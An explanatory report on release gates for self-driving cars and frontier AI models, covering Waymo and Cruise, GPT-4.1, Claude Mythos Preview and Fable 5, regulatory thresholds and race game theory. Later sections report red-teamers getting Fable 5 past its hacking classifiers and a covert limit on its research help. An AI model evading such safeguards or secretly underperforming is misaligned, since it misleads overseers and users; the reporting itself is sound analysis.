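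The freeway problem returned in November 2026, when California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide. It filed one recall over closed lanes, for which it was still working on a repair, and another over intersections where police direct traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour before hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica.

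Koopman calls such clusters risk hot spots, and argues that a low average does not make them acceptable. He imagines a country where self-driving cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a car that has run a red light. He would require cars to meet several conditions at once, including no added risk to vulnerable groups and no unjustified breaches of traffic law. A release gate could likewise test for each kind of failure separately, but every extra test needs its own evidence and adds another chance of rejecting a good update.

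Waymo limits where its cars drive, which made these faults easier to contain. The company could stop driving on freeways and keep serving city streets, and because it owns the cars, it could update the whole fleet at once.

### Cruise's expansion and closure

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, expanded more aggressively. In June 2022 it began charging for driverless rides at night in part of San Francisco. By October 2023 it was also carrying passengers in Phoenix, Austin and Houston. On 10 August 2023 a California regulator allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite the fire department's complaints that driverless cars obstructed its crews. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told the company to halve its fleet in the city.

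On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a crash, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. According to the department, Cruise had not at first disclosed the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned in November. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

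Competition probably explains much of Cruise's speed. GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and Cruise was competing with Waymo for the same city. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that insiders blamed Cruise's problems on a culture that put speed ahead of safety. But Cruise's own choices also mattered, since Waymo received the same permission on the same day, faced the same competition and kept its permits. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed the company's failure to be open about the crash on poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators.

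Competition explains the crash itself less well. Pulling over is usually the safe thing to do after a collision, and Cruise's earlier records were unlikely to include a person trapped under a car. Comparing the software with its previous version would not have revealed the problem if both versions pulled over after a collision. Slower expansion would have made such an event less likely in any given month but would not have removed the fault.

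Rivalry did contribute to the closure. GM cited an increasingly competitive market, along with the time and money that expansion would take. In this case Waymo, which expanded more carefully, won more of the market, although it also had a rich parent in Google's owner, Alphabet. Outsiders still can't say how much more dangerous Cruise's cars were. IIHS identified 50 crashes involving Cruise that were serious enough to report to the police, but it had mileage figures only for Waymo, so it could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise.

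### What carries over to general AI models

Developers of chatbots and coding agents face much of the same statistical problem. They can show a large improvement with little data, but may need a hundred times as much to show that a small update did no harm. An overall score can keep improving while a new version starts to fail in one kind of situation, as Waymo's cars did around school buses.

RAND's calculation of the harm from delay is harder to apply to general AI models. Researchers can count road deaths and miles driven, and compare self-driving cars with human drivers on the same streets. A general model has no comparable unit of use, since one conversation may be about a recipe and the next about a dangerous virus. It also has no single human benchmark, because the same model does the work of a tutor, a programmer and a friend, and often does things that nobody would otherwise have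 done. OpenAI can measure how often a new model lies about its tools or gives better answers to doctors, but it has no common scale for weighing one against the other. The argument that delay leads to deaths is therefore strongest for narrow uses such as reading medical scans, where a developer can count the diagnoses that the current system misses.

Self-driving cars and general AI models also differ in their worst outcomes. A car crash usually harms a few people, so a regulator can reasonably weigh the deaths an early release might cause against those it might prevent. A general model could help someone make a biological weapon, which could kill far more people in a single event than a crash could. A robotaxi company can also keep its cars off freeways until it has evidence about freeway driving. The developer of a general model can restrict some users, tools and topics, but people can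 often get around a topic restriction by putting the request in a different form.

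## A minor update and a large leap: GPT-4.1 and Claude Mythos Preview

If a rule requires more evidence for large changes than for small ones, someone has to decide which changes are large. For medical devices, the law and the FDA largely settle this, but developers of general AI models have mostly decided for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because the company did not consider it a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. A year later its rival Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview so much better at hacking than earlier models that it withheld the model from the public.

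### GPT-4.1 and the missing report

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers through its API on 14 April 2025. The company said the model beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. OpenAI did not publish a system card with the release. When asked about this, a spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes two critics. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called system cards the industry's main tool for describing its safety tests, though no law required them. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued that GPT-4.1's improved performance made a report more important, because a more capable model can do more harm.

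OpenAI justified not publishing a safety report by comparing GPT-4.1 with the best models available. A company about to switch from GPT-4o needed a comparison with GPT-4o, because a model can be well behind the frontier and still behave very differently from the one it replaces. CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. That is one test by a firm that sells such tests, but a safety report could have given customers OpenAI's own figures to compare with it.

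Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a full system card. They were the first models it had assessed under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The policy also lets OpenAI relax some safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without them. OpenAI concluded that neither model reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It still published a full report on both, but published none on GPT-4.1 because of how it had classified that model.

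In May, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT users and gave a smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, to free users as well. It also opened a web page of safety test results that included GPT-4.1. By then, developers had been using the model for a month. The label "not a frontier model" described the model's capabilities, so it didn't change when more people got access.

OpenAI later began publishing short reports for smaller updates, rather than a full system card or nothing. With GPT-5.1, in November 2025, it published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that updated the basic safety results and included tests on mental health and emotional reliance. A short report like this takes little work, so a developer has less reason to argue that an update doesn't need one.

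### Why a threshold rewards splitting

Suppose a rule requires an eight-week review whenever a new version scores more than 5 points higher than its predecessor on a set of tests. A developer whose new model scores 20 points higher can wait eight weeks, or release five versions a week apart, each 4 points better than the last. The fifth version comes out four weeks after the first, and none needs a review. The intermediate versions take little extra work, because developers already save snapshots of a model during training.

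The result resembles bio-creep, except that the developer picks the size of each step to fit the rule. The developer can also pick the measure. If only a broad test of knowledge counts, the rule won't restrict a model that gains 4 points on that test and 30 on a test of hacking.

Under the strict release rule, by contrast, a developer should split a large change, because intermediate releases can make the records far more informative, as they did for the assistant that asks questions. Splitting lets a developer avoid the check only if small changes are exempt from it.

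A regulator can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had a full review. In the example, the second release would be 8 points above the reviewed version, which would trigger a review. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, works roughly this way. The company regularly publishes a Risk Report on all its models. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it has to explain publicly how the new model changes the analysis. Small gains would eventually add up to a significant one, although Anthropic decides when that has happened.

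### A leap in hacking ability

Mythos Preview clearly crossed that line. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, describes a larger jump in capabilities than most of the company's earlier releases had brought. Early signs in training worried the company, so for the first time it spent 24 hours testing an early version for misaligned behaviour before giving it to staff. Employees began using it on 24 February. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help.

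Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview even though its scaling policy did not require it to withhold the model. Under that policy, the company had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. With GPT-4o, by contrast, OpenAI had given good test results more weight than its testers' unease.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. No one defended the simulated network, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test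 doesn't show whether it could break into a well-defended system.

The size of the leap in this result depends on the measure used. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, 38% more than the 16 completed by the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The success rate for the full attack rose from zero to 30%, and this is the figure that matters to an attacker who wants control of the whole network. A developer who wanted to call the change small could report only the 38% gain in steps, and the report would be accurate.

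Versions of a model with different capabilities can also share a name. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that the earlier checkpoint had failed. Anthropic had given its partners the newer checkpoint, so AISI's first results understated the capabilities of the model those partners were using.

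*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits known flaws, and Epoch AI found the gain in discovering new ones much less clear. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but spending on finding them had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

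Mythos Preview's seven-month lead over the earlier trend complicates the case for small steps. Had that trend continued, a series of ordinary updates would have reached the same hacking ability by about November 2026, perhaps without any single release large enough to alarm anyone. The danger to a hospital's computers depends on what an attacker's model can do, however many releases it took to get there. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) notes that Opus 4.6 had already made a notable jump in February. Anthropic released that model to everyone, without the filters that now block hacking requests.

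### What the old records could have shown

Anthropic could have learned from records of Opus 4.6 how many people asked for help with hacking and what they asked for, but little about what would happen once a model could do most of what they asked. According to Epoch AI, earlier models could rarely write an exploit that runs an attacker's own code on the target machine, but Mythos Preview often could.

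In this situation importance weights can make a new model look safer than it is. Scoring untried actions as zero is cautious when the score measures benefits. But if a developer uses the same method to estimate the number of successful attacks, and the old model never managed one, the estimate for the new model is also zero. The developer could avoid this by scoring every harmless task as 1 and every attack as 0, so that anything untried counts as an attack. The gate would then block the new model, but only because the records have no data on what it newly does, so it would also block a model whose new ability was harmless.

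Having the new model answer old requests would have worked better, within limits. Someone would have to run its code against a copy of the target, since a grader can't always tell whether an exploit works by reading it. Also, few people would have asked Opus 4.6 to take over a network by itself if they knew it would fail. Anthropic did use old transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code, to check whether Mythos Preview took destructive actions. That tests how careful the model is during ordinary work, not what an attacker could do with it.

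Anthropic used purpose-built tests to look for new abilities, but Mythos Preview reached the top of many of the most objective ones. The company therefore relied more on trends and on reports from its own staff, and it acknowledged that both were less reliable.

### Restricted access in place of records

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the alternative on the same day as the system card. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations would use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. This is staged exposure by type of user, because the model went first to those with the most reason to repair the flaws it found.

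Their work supplied records of real use that the old model could not have produced. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. But these records came from security staff whose terms limited them to defence. They show what a skilled defender can do with the model, but very little about how often the public would misuse it or whether safeguards would prevent that misuse.

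The start date of the release was also disputed. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a LessWrong post, points out that some partners had the model well before 7 April, when Anthropic published its risk analysis. If their access counted as public deployment, the analysis was late. Anthropic might answer that the wider group of 40 organisations received access only on that day, but the post calls this distinction unprincipled. A developer can therefore avoid or delay a requirement by how it classifies the release as well as the change.

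### Claude Fable 5

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. On 9 June it released one, Claude Fable 5, which was slightly more capable than Mythos Preview in most respects. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects one of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the reply instead. Anthropic gave trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

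This resembles the baseline bootstrapping of Laroche and colleagues, in which a new policy copies the old one wherever there are few records. Fable 5 instead returns to an older model where the danger is high, but this solves the same problem. Users get a large improvement in most subjects at once, and the change stays small where a mistake could be disastrous. Anthropic reported that the older model was used in fewer than 5% of sessions.

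The method works only if the classifiers recognise a dangerous request. Outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards across a whole class of harmful tasks, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, went to the older model. It also began storing all traffic with its most capable models for 30 days so it could investigate attacks spread over many requests.

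Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, within three days of the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the ban the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

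In its defence, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models already available to the public could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. By that measure, the breach had added nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

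Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had secretly limited how well the model could help with AI research, as a safeguard, and dropped the secrecy after researchers accused it of sabotage. Besides raising a question of honesty, hidden limits make later releases harder to evaluate, because a researcher who compares the next model with Fable 5 could mistake the removal of a limit for a gain in ability.

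### Who gained and who lost

The public waited nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. The partners gained most from the delay, since they could repair their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, had a harder time. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to them by 22 May, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Counting flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 97 of 1,596 had been fixed. Most were still within the usual 90 days for a repair, so the low totals don't mean the project had failed, but they do show how slowly the benefits arrived.

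Schneier, a well-known security expert, was more sceptical in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He called the project a fantastic public relations move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic asked for trust while withholding details. Epoch AI's review partly supports him on finding flaws but not on exploiting them. Publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, so Anthropic had a reason to withhold details, but withholding them also prevented outsiders from checking whether the delay was worthwhile.

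The head start was shorter than defenders had hoped. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported on 5 May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's network attack in two of ten attempts, against three for Mythos Preview. The stronger version of Mythos Preview kept a clearer lead. Still, anyone left off Anthropic's list had to face better-equipped attackers without the best tool for defence, and small companies and hospitals were among the most likely to be left off. Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, and in October it replaced the arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

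Other users, most of whom had no interest in hacking, went nine weeks without a better model for programming, research and office work. Anthropic could have given them those benefits in April if it had already built classifiers to separate dangerous uses from the rest, so the delay was partly due to the time needed to build them.

### The EU's two definitions

Lawmakers have also had to define a changed model, and a series of ten updates, each just below the threshold, is a useful test of the definition. The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and extra duties on those whose models could cause large-scale harm. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies that sign it can meet the extra duties. If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, the company can skip some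 of the work, including tests by independent outsiders.

To qualify, a model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of the same model. If the company shows that the largest is safe and protects the smaller two in the same way, it has little left to do for them.

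The code requires the reference model to have completed the full assessment, or to have been on the market before the code appeared. Suppose ten updates each raise a hacking score by 1 point, which the developer considers negligible. Each update would qualify if compared with its predecessor, but the tenth scores 10 points above the fixed reference and should not qualify. This protection would disappear if a model that had skipped steps under the exemption could serve as the next reference. Saturated benchmarks are a more practical weakness, because once a reference model scores close to the maximum, as Mythos Preview did on several hacking tests, a far more dangerous successor can match its score.

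The second definition concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses "more than one-third of the original model's training compute", meaning the amount of calculation used to train it. If regulators judged modifications separately, ten at 30% each would all fall below the threshold, yet together they would use three times the original training compute. If each used 30% of the total so far, the total would grow almost 14-fold. Regulators could prevent this by adding up successive modifications, so that the second would cross the threshold.

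This threshold doesn't apply to a company's changes to its own models. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further development by the original provider belongs to the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. A company therefore doesn't change its duties by splitting a change into ten updates. But one huge update doesn't count as a new model either, so the Code of Practice has to cover it in another way. Companies that sign must update their safety report when a model's abilities change materially, and usually at least every six months for their most capable models, so ten small updates could all fall between two reports.

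### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, so splitting the training into ten parts doesn't keep a model below the threshold.

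The law is much less exact about modifications and does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. If a company's framework has it compare each update with the one before, all ten can pass without a report. If it has to compare them with the last version it reported on, the second or third would probably need one. Both approaches seem to fit the wording of the law, but a large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a fine of up to $1 million.

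New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and it uses the same phrase, so the result for the ten updates is the same.

Under either law, OpenAI could not have exempted GPT-4.1 because the company had better models. GPT-4.1 would have needed a report if its training had used more than 10²⁶ operations, whether it counted as a new model or as a substantial modification of GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published how many operations the training used, so outsiders would have had to trust the company's statement about whether the model exceeded the threshold.

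## What rivals do to release gates

A developer may skip its release gate if it expects a rival to skip first, however the law defines a large change. This incentive appears in a simple game where two developers each decide whether to keep their gate. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both skip it, neither gets ahead and both release worse products, so each gets 2. If only one skips it, that developer reaches the market first and gets 4, while the other gets 1. The table shows one developer's payoff, with and without a penalty of 1.5 for skipping.

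| Developer's choice | Rival keeps its gate | Rival skips its gate | With penalty, rival keeps | With penalty, rival skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the gate | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Skip the gate | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Without the penalty, a developer gains 1 by skipping the gate whatever its rival does, so both skip and get 2 each, when they would get 3 each if both kept it. With the penalty of 1.5, keeping the gate is better by 0.5, again whatever the rival does. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if it were certain. But if inspectors catch only half of the developers who skip, the expected penalty is 0.75, and skipping is again the better choice.

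Repeated play can also protect the gates. Suppose each developer keeps its gate until the other skips one, then skips its own for good. A developer that skips first gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. If the chance of another round is always above one half, that developer loses more than it gains on average. But this requires each developer to see whether the other kept its gate, which is hard because most release tests happen inside the company.

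### What the race models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

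If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses

safety = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. With more safety than this, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety far enough to win. A leader that is 0.3 ahead, with enmity at 0.6, can afford a safety level of 0.5. If its lead halves, so does its safety. If enmity falls to 0.3, it can be completely safe without losing the race.

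More rivals make the race more dangerous because the leader's advantage is usually smaller. Information about capabilities also increases the danger because closely matched teams know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. The table gives the average chance of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and teams dislike a rival's victory as much as a disaster (e = 1).

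| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 67% |
| Five | 80% | 83% |

The percentages are high because the model assumes that an AI built with no safety work always causes a disaster. The direction of the effects is more informative, and suggests that published test scores could intensify a race by showing how close the competitors are. But developers need to know whether rivals keep their gates in order to cooperate in the repeated game.

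Han, Moniz Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, modelled a race with many rounds. Unsafe development is s times as fast as safe development but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last choice. Developers tend to imitate whichever strategy earns the most.

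When a large prize is within reach, the outcome depends on the risk that unsafe work causes a setback. If unsafe work is s times as fast as safe work, this risk has two thresholds, 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), which are 33% and 78% when s is 1.5. Below 33%, the developers as a group earn more by being unsafe, since the extra speed outweighs the setbacks. Above 78%, safe development spreads without regulation. In between, developers tend to become unsafe although they would all earn more if they were all safe. A rule that enforces safety helps them most in this range. These thresholds count only the developers' gains and losses, so if a failure also harms the public, regulation is justified at lower risks too.

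The results were similar with more than two developers. Information matters in this model because a developer can copy its rival only if it can see what the rival did. But the size of the lead has no effect on any of the three strategies, so the model can't show how a developer behaves when it falls behind.

### An experiment with a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 volunteers online to test this. Of these, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. About 44% of them came from South Africa and 11% from Poland.

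The players competed in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Players also earned small amounts in each round. Each earned 1 unit if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. At the end, a setback could take away everything a player had earned in the race, but only if that player had won or tied. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

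Fernández Domingos and Han predicted, before collecting the data, that players would choose unsafe development less often with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, but both groups chose it 56% of the time. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time. The gap between the 10% group and each of the others was about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. A separate test of players' willingness to gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

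The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win. With the 90% maximum, that choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both stay safe. With the 60% maximum, the player can expect about 103 units, so the two groups had almost the same reason to make one unsafe choice.

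The findings about rivals come from analyses that the researchers had not planned. The clearest finding was that a player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. For a player who would otherwise be unsafe half the time, that would mean being unsafe about 70% of the time.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen safely in a round, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.11). After a player had made an unsafe choice, being ahead was, if anything, linked to slightly more risk-taking. The researchers had planned to use a type of analysis that allows for some pairs being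 more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, neither the rival's last choice nor the player's position quite reached significance.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take fewer risks without one. The setbacks harmed only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm other people. The players were playing for a few pounds and had no safety team, board or regulator. The experiment somewhat supports the idea that one developer's shortcut encourages others to follow, but it gives little basis for estimating how often companies would do so.

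### OpenAI's clause on rivals

A developer can also write its response to rivals into its own rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published on 15 April 2025, announced that the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
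- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected the reactions. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, saw it as part of a race to the bottom. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more broadly that companies might drop risks from their policies just as their systems came close to posing them. Other experts praised OpenAI for publishing the framework at all and for clarifying its risk categories.

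The conditions make the clause much narrower than permission to copy any rival, but two of them depend on what the rival has already done. Once a dangerous system is on the market, a second one may add little to the total risk, so the third condition becomes easier to meet. The fourth sets a minimum that falls whenever the least careful developer lowers its standards. If that developer's safeguards rated 5 on some scale, OpenAI could go from 10 to 6 and still be more protective. If the developer then dropped to 3, OpenAI could drop to 4, a decline that resembles bio-creep.

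The clause appears to be still in force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It doesn't replace the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework contains no exception for the conduct of rivals. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels until further safeguards have reduced them. Even if OpenAI used the clause to relax the older framework's standard, it would therefore still have to meet the new one for the models the new framework covers.

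### What Anthropic promises to do alone

Anthropic has changed its position more explicitly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks below acceptable levels. The commitment applied whatever other companies did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy linked capability levels to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause.

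Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

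Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic changed the commitment in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledges has not yet arisen.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

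| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those measures, and delay as needed until it does |
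| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments match the race models, in which a company with a large lead has time to wait and one whose rivals are careful can safely be careful too. Anthropic doesn't commit to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a gate is under the most pressure, but it says it would strongly consider pausing. If it goes ahead mainly because others pose similar risks, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

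thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, describes the new version as basically giving up on hard commitments about releasing models. It also credits the earlier policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks of their own. That matters for the repeated game, since a firm promise gives rivals a reason to cooperate, and they have less reason to trust the next promise if the company can withdraw this one.

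Companies can do more or less than they promise. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it also moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. Amodei called the six-week training delay proactive and not a response to a particular danger, and wrote that holding models back had led to "costly delays". KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI had stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

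The simple game does not predict these decisions, because a developer in that game always gains by going ahead. The companies may value safety for its own sake, expect a failure to be expensive, or feel secure enough to wait. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, so it could wait more easily than a company short of money.

### Breaches, revisions and allegations

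A company that openly changes a voluntary policy has not breached it, so not all of these cases show companies breaking their promises under pressure. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's rewrite are both open revisions, as is another change OpenAI made in April 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. That change matters for the release rule because fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour a great deal.

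In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several places where it had not followed the requirements to the letter (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The tests in one area had not been designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it did not attribute them to competition. It then extended the three-month interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed tests.

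The evidence that testing times have shrunk is weaker. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* refers to reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. These are allegations about a general trend. OpenAI said in 2025 that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated evaluations to keep up. A company loses nothing by finishing sooner if it runs the same tests in parallel, but it may miss faults that nobody thought to test for if it gives people less time to explore a model. To tell which has happened, outsiders would need to know which tests each model received, how long each took, and what the longer reviews used to find.

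### How a shortcut becomes normal

Standards can also fall without anyone deciding to break a rule. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply an idea from research on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An organisation departs from a safety standard, nothing goes wrong, and people gradually come to see the departure as normal. They may sincerely believe they are being safe.

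Barkett and colleagues identify four causes. Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle, until those who want to stop have to prove there is a danger. Past success makes the next risk look smaller. The way an organisation divides its work keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Outside inspectors become too close to the companies they inspect.

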